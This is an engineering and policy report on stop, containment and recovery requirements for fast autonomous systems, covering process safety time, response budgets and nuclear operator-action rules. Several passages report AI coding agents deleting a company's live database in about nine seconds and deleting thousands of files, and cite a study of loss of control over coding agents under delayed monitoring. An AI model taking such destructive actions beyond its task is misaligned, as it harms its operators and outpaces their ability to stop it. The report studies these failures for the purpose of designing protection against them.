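# Containment, shutdown and recovery requirements for fast-acting autonomous systems

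## Why speed changes what stopping requires

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route and trading software that places its own orders. When such a system goes wrong, somebody or something has to stop it, limit the damage and put things right afterwards. How hard that is depends heavily on how fast the system acts.

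Platform lifts, which raise wheelchair users from one level to another, are among the slowest powered machines. Stannah's *Lowriser Brochure* (2025) lists a speed of 0.02 metres per second and an emergency stop button. If a passenger takes five seconds to notice trouble and press the button, the lift moves ten centimetres. At 0.15 metres per second, the top speed covered by the British standards body BSI's platform-lift standard, it would move 75 centimetres in that time. In April 2026, an AI coding agent (an AI model that can take actions through tools as well as produce text) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). If an alert had gone out in the first second, someone would have had about eight more to see it, understand it and cut off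 the agent's access.

Whether a stop prevents harm depends on two durations. Time to harm is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. Process engineers call this process safety time. Response time runs from the first detectable sign of the failure until the stop has taken full effect. A stop prevents the harm only if the response time, plus any delay between the failure and its first detectable sign, is shorter than the time to harm.

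People may not stop a system even when they have time to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, describes an escalator in Massachusetts where riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them.

### The terms

A stop is any action, by a person or an automatic mechanism, that ends some or all of a system's harmful activity. Examples are the lift passenger pushing the button and a company cancelling an agent's password. Containment limits how fast or how far a system can act, or how much is at stake when it does, which caps the damage done before a stop takes effect. For example, an agent whose password opens only a test copy of a database can destroy only that copy. Recovery means repairing the damage, restoring service and deciding that the system may run again. A company might reload a database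 from a backup and later decide to let the agent back in. Tight coupling is a connection between parts so close that a failure in one can reach the others before anyone can separate them, as when cars drive nose to tail on a motorway and one driver brakes.

Three further terms describe the role people play in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, as when a coding agent waits for a "yes" before every command. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can intervene, as a driver does with adaptive cruise control. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human input, as an airbag does.

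DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the term "human in the loop" back to at least 1965, when it appeared in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA. DiNapoli also quotes the three categories that Human Rights Watch applied to weapons in 2012. Robots with a human in the loop select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those with a human on the loop do so under an operator who can override them, and those with a human out of the loop need no human input. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to drop these terms, partly because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is on the loop if it covers only speed and following distance, but in the loop if it also covers steering and the decision to switch the system on. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no threshold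 for how much the person must contribute.

Speed adds a difficulty because none of the three terms includes a duration. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide at "the speed of relevance". The system then no longer waits for approval, but human oversight is useful only if the person watching can respond before harm occurs, and a person who cannot is formally on the loop but in practice out of it.

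### Wiener's argument

The idea that speed alone can defeat human control goes back to Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief, which he ascribed to the man in the street, that people can step in and change a machine's course at any time. He also rejected the premise behind it, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it.

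A machine can escape its owners' control without being more intelligent than they are. Over a limited range of tasks, it is faster and more precise than a person, and people may not understand what it was doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. Wiener gives the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can perceive the danger and brake.

Wiener argued that people act by feedback, observing the results of what they do and correcting themselves. Someone with the power to change a machine's course therefore also needs the information that would prompt them to do it. When a machine handles its incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener compared this lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a disease that can leave a patient's muscles and motor nerves sound but take away any sense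 of where the limbs are, so that the patient can no more stand up than a paralysed person could.

Whether a machine can be stopped in time depends on how fast it acts relative to how fast news of trouble reaches someone who can intervene. In one of Wiener's examples, which is slow by the standards of electronics, a bottle factory programmed to maximise output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener noted that similar problems arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales work together, whichever is faster.

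Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. But getting the purpose right is not enough, because a machine with the right purpose and a broken sensor can do the same damage as one with the wrong purpose. So can an agent that sets out to fix a login problem in a test environment and deletes the live data by mistake, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS. A fast action can also be reversible, as the PocketOS deletion was, because the company that hosted the database held other copies and restored the data.

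Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist behind IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Wiener had used the program as an example of a machine that learns to beat its programmer. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, from Today in Science History, quotes Samuel's statement that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them. Even if Samuel was right, the point about timing still stands, because a program that does only what its instructions imply can still finish before anyone sees what they implied. Samuel also allowed for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", and handling malfunctions is a large part of the purpose of a stop.

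More recent work on AI includes Wiener's condition in its definition of loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents used inside the companies that develop them. It defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. One hazard it lists is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has already produced harmful output. This could happen because the right person sees the need but the organisation takes too long to decide, or because a warning sits in a queue. The monitoring arrangements, which the paper reconstructs from public documents, include a thirty-minute delay. The analysis concerns a generic company, so it identifies ways control could fail and does not document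 an actual failure.

### Perrow and tight coupling

Wiener mostly had in mind one machine and the people in charge of it. The sociologist Charles Perrow looked at whole installations, in which trouble spreads from part to part. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It takes the term "tight coupling" from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*).

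Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the marks of a tightly coupled system. Processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder and improvise. Most of the marks of tight coupling concern time, and AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book on a US government patient-safety site, likewise describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has begun.

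Perrow's theory combines tight coupling with interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so its failures are hard to isolate but easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine in ways that baffle the operators and spread before they understand what is happening. Three Mile Island involved four failures, and by Perrow's account the operators would have handled any one of them easily. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, even if they are rare.

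Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his diagnosis but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning extra safety devices and backups. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can itself cause accidents; at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully controlled handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

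Perrow, too, cites air traffic control as a case of loosened coupling, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks and is about cost. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow stressed that operators of risky systems choose tight coupling for its economy and throughput and face pressure to run hotter and faster. Perrow also raised the problem of who should decide in an emergency. Fast processes favour a central authority with a view of the whole system, but only the operators close to the trouble can make sense of an unexpected interaction. Perrow saw no clear way out short of massive and inefficient redesign.

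### How fast is fast

The systems in question differ in speed by many orders of magnitude. The figures below are rough, and individual installations will fall outside them.

| System | Time for one action | Time in which an error or fault can do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay (detects a fault on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open) | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | Tenths of a second to seconds |
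| Trading program | Microseconds to milliseconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Weapons engagement (close-range defence against missiles) | Tenths of a second to seconds | Seconds |
| Software agent | Seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Chemical plant | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours, but seconds for some reactions |

Unlike the rest, the relay is itself a stop, and the harm it must stop in time comes from the electrical fault. For software agents, the nine seconds at PocketOS are towards the fast end. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported a slower case, in which an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

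The times in the first column help determine whether a person could approve each action, and a trading program clearly acts too fast for that. The times in the second column help determine whether a person could halt a series of actions once it has started to go wrong. This is sometimes possible with trading programs, because losses build up over many orders, but it is not possible with a fault on a power line.

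### Closing the gap

When the response time is longer than the time to harm, there are three ways to close the gap: stop faster, slow the machine, or limit what it can do in the meantime. A little arithmetic shows how they differ. Suppose a system does damage at a steady rate *r*, that a time *t* passes between the first damage and the moment the stop takes full effect, and that some limit *L* caps the total. Then

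damage = the smaller of *r* × *t* and *L*.

In the case that Fadilpašić reported, *r* was a little under 480 files a second. A person who needed ten seconds to halt the agent would lose about 4,800 files. An automatic stop, triggered by a separate device or program, might act within one second and cut the loss to about 480. Slowing the agent to ten deletions a second would limit the loss to 100 files even if the person still took ten seconds. Requiring the agent to get permission again after every 50 deletions would limit the loss to 50, however long the stop took.

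The steady rate is a simplification, because in a tightly coupled system each failure can set off others, and the damage then grows faster than *r* × *t*. If an agent runs in several places at once, *t* ends only when the last instance has halted; Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Sometimes a single command does all the damage, and a stop that begins after it cannot help. This happened at PocketOS, where the agent deleted a whole storage volume in one step. The hosting provider responded by adding a delay before such deletions take effect, which does not slow the agent's other work.

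Each remedy has a drawback. A stop that reacts faster has less evidence to go on, so it produces more false stops, which halt a system when nothing dangerous is happening. Slower machines do less work. Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American design but far less efficient. Limits hinder legitimate large jobs. When an AI model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, Carlucci and colleagues would require the developer either to strengthen the safeguards or to restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. Slowing down is also not always practical. The crew of a missile defence cannot slow the incoming missile, and a trading firm that slows its own program may lose business to quicker rivals, so both are left with faster stops and tighter limits.

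## How much time there is between a failure and the harm

Process safety time is the process engineers' counterpart of the time to harm. Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards define it slightly differently. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, it runs from a failure that could lead to a hazardous event to "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent that event, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. In IEC 61511, the version for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, it starts at the same failure but ends at the hazardous event itself, assuming the automatic stop does nothing.

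The two endpoints differ when a plant responds slowly to a remedy. Suppose a reactor would burst ten minutes after its cooling failed, and any remedy needs two minutes to take effect. The process safety time is then eight minutes under IEC 61508 and ten under IEC 61511. A note in IEC 61511 removes the practical difference by requiring the stop to finish early enough to allow for such lags.

Both intervals end at a hazardous event, not an injury. Such an event can cause harm, as Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* explains, and whether it does depends on who is nearby and whether they can escape. Process safety time is a cautious estimate of the time to harm because it doesn't allow for people escaping.

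### When the clock starts

Both definitions start the clock at the failure. Many engineers start it later, at the trip point, which is the sensor reading that triggers the automatic stop. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) does this because it may be impossible to tell when the original failure happened. A cooling pipe, for instance, can clog over weeks. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the IEC definition but counts from the alarm setting.

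The choice of when to start counting can change the answer several-fold. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, PTQ, 2025) describes a British refinery where water sprays cool the steam before it enters older pipework. In its simulation, if all the spray water fails, the pipe wall reaches its limit of 280 °C after 5 minutes 6 seconds. The automatic stop triggers only when the steam reaches 400 °C, which takes 3 minutes 47 seconds and leaves 1 minute 19 seconds to shut off the steam. A valve that took three minutes to close would fit within the process safety time as IEC 61511 defines it, which is counted from the failure, but it would close 1 minute 41 seconds after the pipe had reached its limit.

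Cenosco's *Verifying SIF Response Time*, a manual for a safety-management program, defines process safety time as starting when the process reaches the trip setting. The program displays a green tick when the equipment's response time is shorter than the process safety time the user has entered. A user who entered the longer IEC figure could therefore get a green tick for a stop that is too slow.

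The IEC 61511 committee has discussed a separate term, "maximum equipment response time", to prevent this confusion. Ed Marszal, a committee member, explained the proposal in January 2025 on a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis. In his example, a pump that cools a reactor fails. The coolant keeps flowing briefly, the reactor warms through its normal range, and the heat then has to pass through the metal sleeve around the temperature sensor. Minutes may pass before the sensor reaches the trip point, and the automatic stop cannot act until it does. The proposed term would cover only the time from that point until the vessel bursts.

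Marszal expected the next edition to set the response time requirement in these terms but to keep process safety time because so many engineers use it. The set of documents the IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition. Until a new edition appears, a figure for process safety time is safe to use only if its author has written down the point from which it is measured.

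### The car industry's version

Cars have their own standard, ISO 26262, which calls this time the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Because it is a minimum, the interval reflects the worst case. If a steering fault would push a car out of its lane in two seconds on a straight road and one second on a bend, the interval is one second.

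Engineers can record definitively when a fault occurred, but in current practice they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event began. In a hypothetical case, a faulty steering motor pushes a car sideways with a steady acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The car is half a metre from the edge of its lane, and a barrier stands two metres beyond that edge. The car leaves its lane after 0.7 seconds and hits the barrier after 1.6 seconds. An engineer who counts leaving the lane as the hazardous event has less than half as much time for a response as one who counts the collision.

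Faults inside the electronics add another delay, because a computer often checks for them only at intervals. If a self-test runs every 100 milliseconds, a fault that appears just after one test can go unnoticed for almost that long. If the car then takes 50 milliseconds to reach a safe state, the total delay is up to 150 milliseconds, which must fit within the fault tolerant time interval. Analog Devices gives a similar rule for industrial machinery, where the test interval plus the reaction time must be less than the process safety time.

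### Building the budget

An automatic stop in a plant has four steps: detecting the problem, deciding to act, transmitting the command and carrying it out. Once engineers know how much time they have, they divide it among these steps, which must together take less than the time available, with some margin.

For the refinery, PTQ gives an estimate for each step. The temperature sensor, which sits in a protective sleeve, takes 5 to 40 seconds to register the change. The safety computer takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the signal takes half a second. The 18-inch valve, driven by compressed air, takes 9 to 18 seconds to close. The total is 15 to 60 seconds, nearly all of it from the sensor and the valve, so a faster computer would hardly shorten it.

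Marszal argues that one figure for the whole stop is not enough, because the valve supplier needs to know how fast the valve must close. Kenexis starts from a general allowance of ten seconds, with one for the sensor, one for the computer and eight for the valve. As a rule of thumb, valves close at about an inch a second. A 30-inch valve therefore needs about 30 seconds, and the engineers must check that the plant can tolerate a total of 32.

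Each entry in the budget should be a worst case. For networked safety equipment, the OPC Foundation defines *safety function response time* as the longest time from the sensor's signal to the safe state, even when errors or failures occur. Measurements alone cannot establish this time, because a thousand tests on a fault-free network may all finish in 40 milliseconds without including a case in which a message is lost and the receiver has to wait before it reacts. The network standard IEC 61784-3, as quoted by Analog Devices, therefore allows measurements only as a plausibility check on the calculated worst case.

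Engineers most easily leave out the time a plant takes to become safe after the valve has closed or the power has gone off. Large motors can take seconds or minutes to run down, and a hot vessel takes time to cool. DOE's *Response Time Requirements and Margins* (1999), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, states that the plant should be robust enough to withstand a disturbance until the controls have detected it, acted on it and brought the plant back to a safe or normal state. If the response is too slow, designers can therefore lengthen the time to harm as well as shorten the response. For example, a tank with twice as much empty space above its trip level takes twice as long to overflow.

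### How much margin

A common rule of thumb is that a stop should take no more than half of the process safety time. Marszal rejects this rule, saying the stop only has to take less than the time available. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary but says a margin is needed because equipment slows down with age, as valves stick, deposits build up on sensors and seals wear. The stop therefore has to be fast enough at the end of the equipment's service life, which a test on the day of installation cannot establish.

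Dearden's formula adds up the response times that the sensor, the computer (or "logic solver") and the valve will have by then. If a part takes *T* seconds when new and slows by a fraction *g* each year, compounded over *M* years, its response time grows to *T* × e^(*gM*). The requirement is

*T*₁e^(*g*₁*M*) + *T*₂e^(*g*₂*M*) + *T*₃e^(*g*₃*M*) < process safety time − possible trip delay,

where the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for the sensor, the computer and the valve. The possible trip delay allows for a trip setting that is slightly off, so that the stop fires late. Dearden starts the clock at the trip point. His full version lets each part have its own service life, since a plant may replace a valve more often than a computer.

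Dearden suggests assuming that response time grows by 0.5% a year for parts that should hardly slow, such as computers and electrical switches, and by 2% for sensors and valves in clean conditions. Where deposits, corrosion or swelling seals are likely, he suggests starting at 7%. He offers these numbers "for want of anything better", so they are an engineer's judgement, not measured averages.

In an invented example, a vessel reaches its limit 60 seconds after the trip point. The stop may fire up to 5 seconds late, which leaves 55 seconds. The new equipment responds in 26 seconds, so it meets the half rule with 4 seconds to spare.

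| Part | Growth per year | New | After 10 years | After 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 2% | 5 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Computer | 0.5% | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Valve | 7% | 20 s | 40 s | 50 s |
| Total | | 26 s | 47 s | 57 s |

The stop passes after 10 years and fails after 13, because the stopping time exceeds the 55-second limit a little more than 12 years after installation. The valve accounts for almost all of the increase in stopping time.

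The half rule fails here because it doesn't account for how long the equipment stays in service. Dearden calculates that it allows response time to grow by about 7% a year over 10 years, but only 3.5% a year over 20. The rule can also be too strict. A level switch that cuts the power to a pump has no valve to stick, and if its response time grows by 0.5% a year, it could use 95% of the available time when new and still be fast enough 10 years later.

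The formula depends on how the slowing proceeds, which is rarely known in advance. Dearden's alternative to 7% compounded is a fixed 10% of the original time each year. If the valve in the example slowed that way, the total after 13 years would be about 53 seconds and the stop would pass. Dearden therefore recommends frequent tests at first, for example after 3, 6 and 12 months, and longer intervals if the results are good. Testers should compare the results with the equipment's performance when new, not with the designer's assumptions. If the valve was assumed to close in 20 seconds but closed in 15 when installed, it should take about 30 seconds after 10 years, and a test result of 35 would be a warning even though the original budget allowed 40.

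A margin for ageing does not protect against a valve that fails to move at all. Engineers account for such random failures separately, by estimating the probability that the stop will fail when needed.

### Using spare time to avoid false stops

A stop that is faster than necessary may shut down a plant that was about to recover. The refinery faced this problem when only part of the spray water failed. In that case the steam passes 280 °C after 44 seconds and levels off at 393 °C, but the pipe wall does not reach its limit until 6 minutes 56 seconds. In the meantime, the ordinary control system might correct the fault by increasing the remaining spray.

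Gould therefore proposed two trip points. At 280 °C a five-minute timer starts, and the plant shuts down only if the steam is still too hot when the timer ends. At 400 °C the plant shuts down immediately. The immediate trip is necessary because the stop relies on temperature alone and cannot distinguish a partial failure from a total one. In a total failure the steam passes 280 °C within six seconds, so the delayed trip would shut the plant down just as the pipe reached its limit.

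The delay leaves 1 minute 12 seconds for the stop in a partial failure, even without any help from the control system. PTQ reports that this should be enough for a response of 15 to 60 seconds. The half rule would allow only 36 seconds, so the slower responses in that range would not satisfy it. There is also little room for ageing if the slowest estimates are right. At Dearden's rates for clean conditions, a stop that took 60 seconds when new would take about 73 after 10 years, which is one second too long. Gould leaves the detailed calculation to the instrument engineers and notes that they could choose a shorter delay.

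### Turning time into distance

Around machinery, the harm often depends on how close a person can get before the machine stops. Engineers can then convert the response time into a distance. The basic formula from ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place safeguards, is

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*,

where *S* is the minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the danger, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the total time the machine takes to stop, and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them.

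Analog Devices gives 1.6 metres per second as the usual assumption for walking speed. Suppose a machine stops half a second after a floor-level scanner detects someone, and a person could reach 1.2 metres past the edge of the scanned area. That edge must then be at least 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.0 metres from the machine. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.8 seconds, the required distance rises to about 2.5 metres, and the original scanner position no longer protects anyone who walks in at that speed. If the factory has room for only 1.6 metres, the machine must stop within a quarter of a second.

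A mobile or swinging robot may move towards the person while it brakes, so the calculation must include its speed too. A better sensor can shorten the required distance even if the machine is no faster. For example, a three-dimensional camera may detect an outstretched arm that a floor-level scanner would miss, which would reduce *C*. Without any allowance for reach, the 2.0 metres in the example would fall to 0.8.

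### Three shapes of harm

In the examples so far, the harm mostly comes all at once, when a pipe overheats or a person reaches a blade. Other failures cause damage that builds up steadily or spreads, and each kind requires a different response.

**A threshold crossed once.** Some harm occurs when a threshold is crossed, as when a tank overflows or a pressure vessel bursts. A stop has to finish before that point to prevent the harm, and may achieve nothing if it is even a second late. The relevant response time is therefore the slowest that could plausibly occur, because a stop that is fast enough on average can still be too slow when a valve sticks.

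Akintoye and Harrow estimate the deadline by dividing the distance to the limit by the speed at which the plant is approaching it. In one of their cases, the alarm on a distillation column sounds at 0.9 bar above atmospheric, and the column's limit is 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by half a bar a minute (an invented rate), the operators would have just under nine minutes. Setting the alarm lower would give them more time but cause more false alarms.

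This estimate assumes a steady rate, but a runaway reaction heats up faster and faster. Suppose a vessel is 40 °C below its limit and warming by 1 °C a minute. At a steady rate it would reach the limit in 40 minutes, but if the rate doubled every five minutes it would take less than 14. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check their estimates against a computer simulation of the plant. The calculation also depends on the hazard. Vestal and Falin, in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, treat overfilling, pressure from unwanted heat and high temperature separately, because the sensors and the behaviour of the equipment differ for each.

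Some failures cause losses that accumulate, as when a program sends out faulty orders or deletes files one by one. There is no single deadline for stopping such a program, because even a late stop saves whatever remains. The time allowed is the largest loss the owner will accept divided by the rate of loss. If a company can tolerate losing $50,000 and the program loses $2,000 a second, the company needs to stop it within 25 seconds of the first faulty order, not the first alert.

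Some failures spread, as when a malicious program copies itself from one computer to another. The damage then depends on the doubling time. If the number of copies doubles every 10 seconds, a single copy becomes 64 after one minute and 4,096 after two. Stopping the program after one minute instead of two therefore reduces the number of copies by a factor of 64, whereas it would only halve a loss that accumulates at a steady rate. Real outbreaks slow down when they run out of new targets, but most of the damage may have been done by then.

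To keep a spreading failure below *N* copies, a stop must take full effect within the doubling time multiplied by log₂ *N*. With a 10-second doubling time, a limit of 1,000 copies allows about 100 seconds. Raising the limit to a million accepts a thousand times more damage but adds only about 100 seconds. Slowing the spread is more effective. If the doubling time rises to 20 seconds, the failure produces 64 copies in two minutes instead of 4,096.

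The stop must also work faster than the failure spreads. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 10 seconds and a clean-up tool removes five copies a second. At 72 copies, the outbreak adds about five new copies a second, so the tool can eliminate a smaller outbreak but falls further behind a larger one. An unchecked outbreak that starts with one copy passes 72 after about 62 seconds. After that, only a measure that acts on many copies at once, such as disconnecting the network, can stop it.

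Many accidents combine these shapes. A leak may release gas steadily until there is enough for an explosion, which then sets fire to nearby tanks. The response has to meet the tightest requirement, which here is to stop the leak before the gas can explode.

### When the time to harm is unknown

Engineers rarely know exactly when a vessel will burst, so Akintoye and Harrow count the available time only until the equipment reaches its design limit, although the vessel would probably survive somewhat longer. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the stop should be fast enough under worst-case conditions. Together these suggest that in uncertain cases the designer should take the fastest plausible failure, assume that nothing else will slow it down, and count the time only until the earliest point where harm could begin.

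This works only if someone can set a lower bound on the time, which may not be possible for a new chemical reaction or a new kind of software. It is then safer to start from the response time, which engineers can calculate or test, and work out how fast the system may run. If a person needs 30 seconds to halt a program and its owner can accept the loss of 60 records, the program should delete no more than two records a second.

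That calculation does not help when a single action can do all the damage, as at PocketOS. If nobody can show that the system would be stopped in time, designers should assume that it will not be. The protection then has to be in place before the system acts, such as a required approval, a delay before the action takes effect or a cap on the possible loss.

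## When a person can be relied on to stop a machine

To stop a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, reach the control and operate it. Process engineers often shorten this to "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act", which Akintoye and Harrow apply to plant operators. Reaching the control should be counted as a separate step, because walking to a valve at the far end of a site may take longer than diagnosing the fault.

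A person can respond in about a second when the danger is obvious and there is only one thing to do. In a review of braking studies, *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"* (2000), Marc Green estimated that drivers need about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to, about 1.25 seconds when they see brake lights ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when surprised, such as by someone stepping into the road. Operators in a nuclear control room may need many minutes, mostly to work out which of many possible faults caused the alarms.

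The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 offers a way to estimate these longer times. The method is set out in an industry proposal that the US nuclear regulator commented on (NRC 2008). The analyst adds up the time until the first alarm, the time for diagnosis and at least one minute for each separate manipulation. Opening two valves and starting a pump would take three minutes if the controls were on different screens. The proposal would have counted them as one manipulation if they shared a screen, and would have allowed only about a minute for diagnosis if at least two alarms pointed to the same response. NRC staff doubted the diagnosis allowance, writing that a computer failure during an accident would set off a cascade of alarms and delay both detection and diagnosis.

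### When an operator's action counts in a nuclear safety case

Regulators "credit" an operator's action when they let a plant's safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, depend on it. Under ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an action could be credited only if the design left operators at least a minimum time. Otherwise, the action had to be automatic. The minimum times were for judging designs, not for predicting how fast a real crew would be. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the time such actions need. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024, according to its *LLWRCC Org Chart*.

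The NRC has been wary of the standard's numbers. In 1995 its staff proposed endorsing the 1994 edition to settle the old question of whether plants should automate more of their operators' emergency actions. The agency's advisory committee recommended against endorsement because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, and its *Item B-17* gives better training, simulators and emergency procedures as the reasons.

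A 1982 analysis in the same file assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful first phase of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on. If those figures were right, automating an early action would cut failures a hundredfold, and giving operators more time would cut them tenfold. The NRC described the uncertainties in the analysis as very large.

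Today the agency judges each action on its own evidence. In its guidance for reviewers (NRC 2016), it accepts the ANS method of breaking a task into parts, but warns that the standard's time intervals were validated on analogue controls and may be wrong for modern ones. The plant's owner must show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake.

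Suppose that operators have 25 minutes, that the action should take 12 and that the worst single mistake would add another 5. The action passes on these estimates, since 17 minutes is less than 25. Because the 13-minute gap between the time available and the time needed is under 30 minutes, the reviewers look more closely, and the preliminary check must use at least two methods. The owner then tests the plant's crews in real time on a full simulator. Their average must be no more than 12 minutes, and each crew's time plus the 5-minute margin must be less than 25, so a single crew that took 21 minutes would fail the test. If the owner cannot make the manual action work, the guidance recommends considering automation.

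Testing every crew reflects the distinction between feasible and reliable actions in NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 report on fires at nuclear plants. An action is feasible if someone can complete it in the available time, even if only one attempt in three succeeds. It is reliable if different crews succeed at a high rate under varying conditions. The distinction mattered because some plants had been relying on operators to work valves and switches by hand where the rules required fire barriers or physical separation. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that doing this without approval broke the rules. A rehearsal cannot fully reproduce smoke, noise or fear, so the report recommends allowing more time than a demonstration takes.

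Plant owners have sometimes changed their assumptions to give operators enough time to act. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota discovered that the plant's emergency water intake might supply too little water after an earthquake. The owner decided that operators would shut off less important users of the water. It assumed they would have time because a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one, and the NRC took enforcement action.

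At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to a new source of water before a storage tank ran down. In 1996 the owner adopted a procedure that left them 11.3 minutes to do this after a small leak of reactor coolant. The procedure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved involved more than ten manual actions. If the new one needed as many, at a minute each, operators would have had little more than a minute for diagnosis. The simulator could not reproduce the worst case, in which a valve failed to close, and the crew tests left out the extra work this would cause. The analysis also ignored plausible operator mistakes. The NRC concluded that the owner had not adequately justified the change. Its general position was that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection", although operators may act to make a plant safe.

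### The thirty-minute rule

Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, automatic systems should keep a nuclear plant safe for about 30 minutes without help from the operators. Faults that develop faster than that need an automatic response.

The number is what ONR calls a design principle, and does not come from measurements of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The rule therefore protects the plant from hasty actions as well as slow ones. Operators may start a safety system early if they see the need, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly.

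ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, counts the 30 minutes from when the plant alerts the operators. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes but counts from the event that caused the trouble. If the instruments took four minutes to reveal a fault, a safety case could rely on the operators from minute 30 under WENRA's rule and from minute 34 under ONR's. The period is only a minimum. If the operators would need 40 minutes for diagnosis, the safety case must assume that they begin to act after 40. Work outside the control room takes longer because someone has to pass on the instruction and someone else has to walk to the equipment.

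ONR accepts shorter times where the task is simple. Its example is a crane driver, who doesn't need half an hour to think because he or she already controls the load, can recognise the few possible faults and always has the same remedy, stopping the crane. The rule applies only to accidents that a plant's design must be able to withstand. Analysts use realistic response times when they estimate overall risk. The principles behind the rule are under revision, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date of the new version.

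### Alarms as part of a safety system

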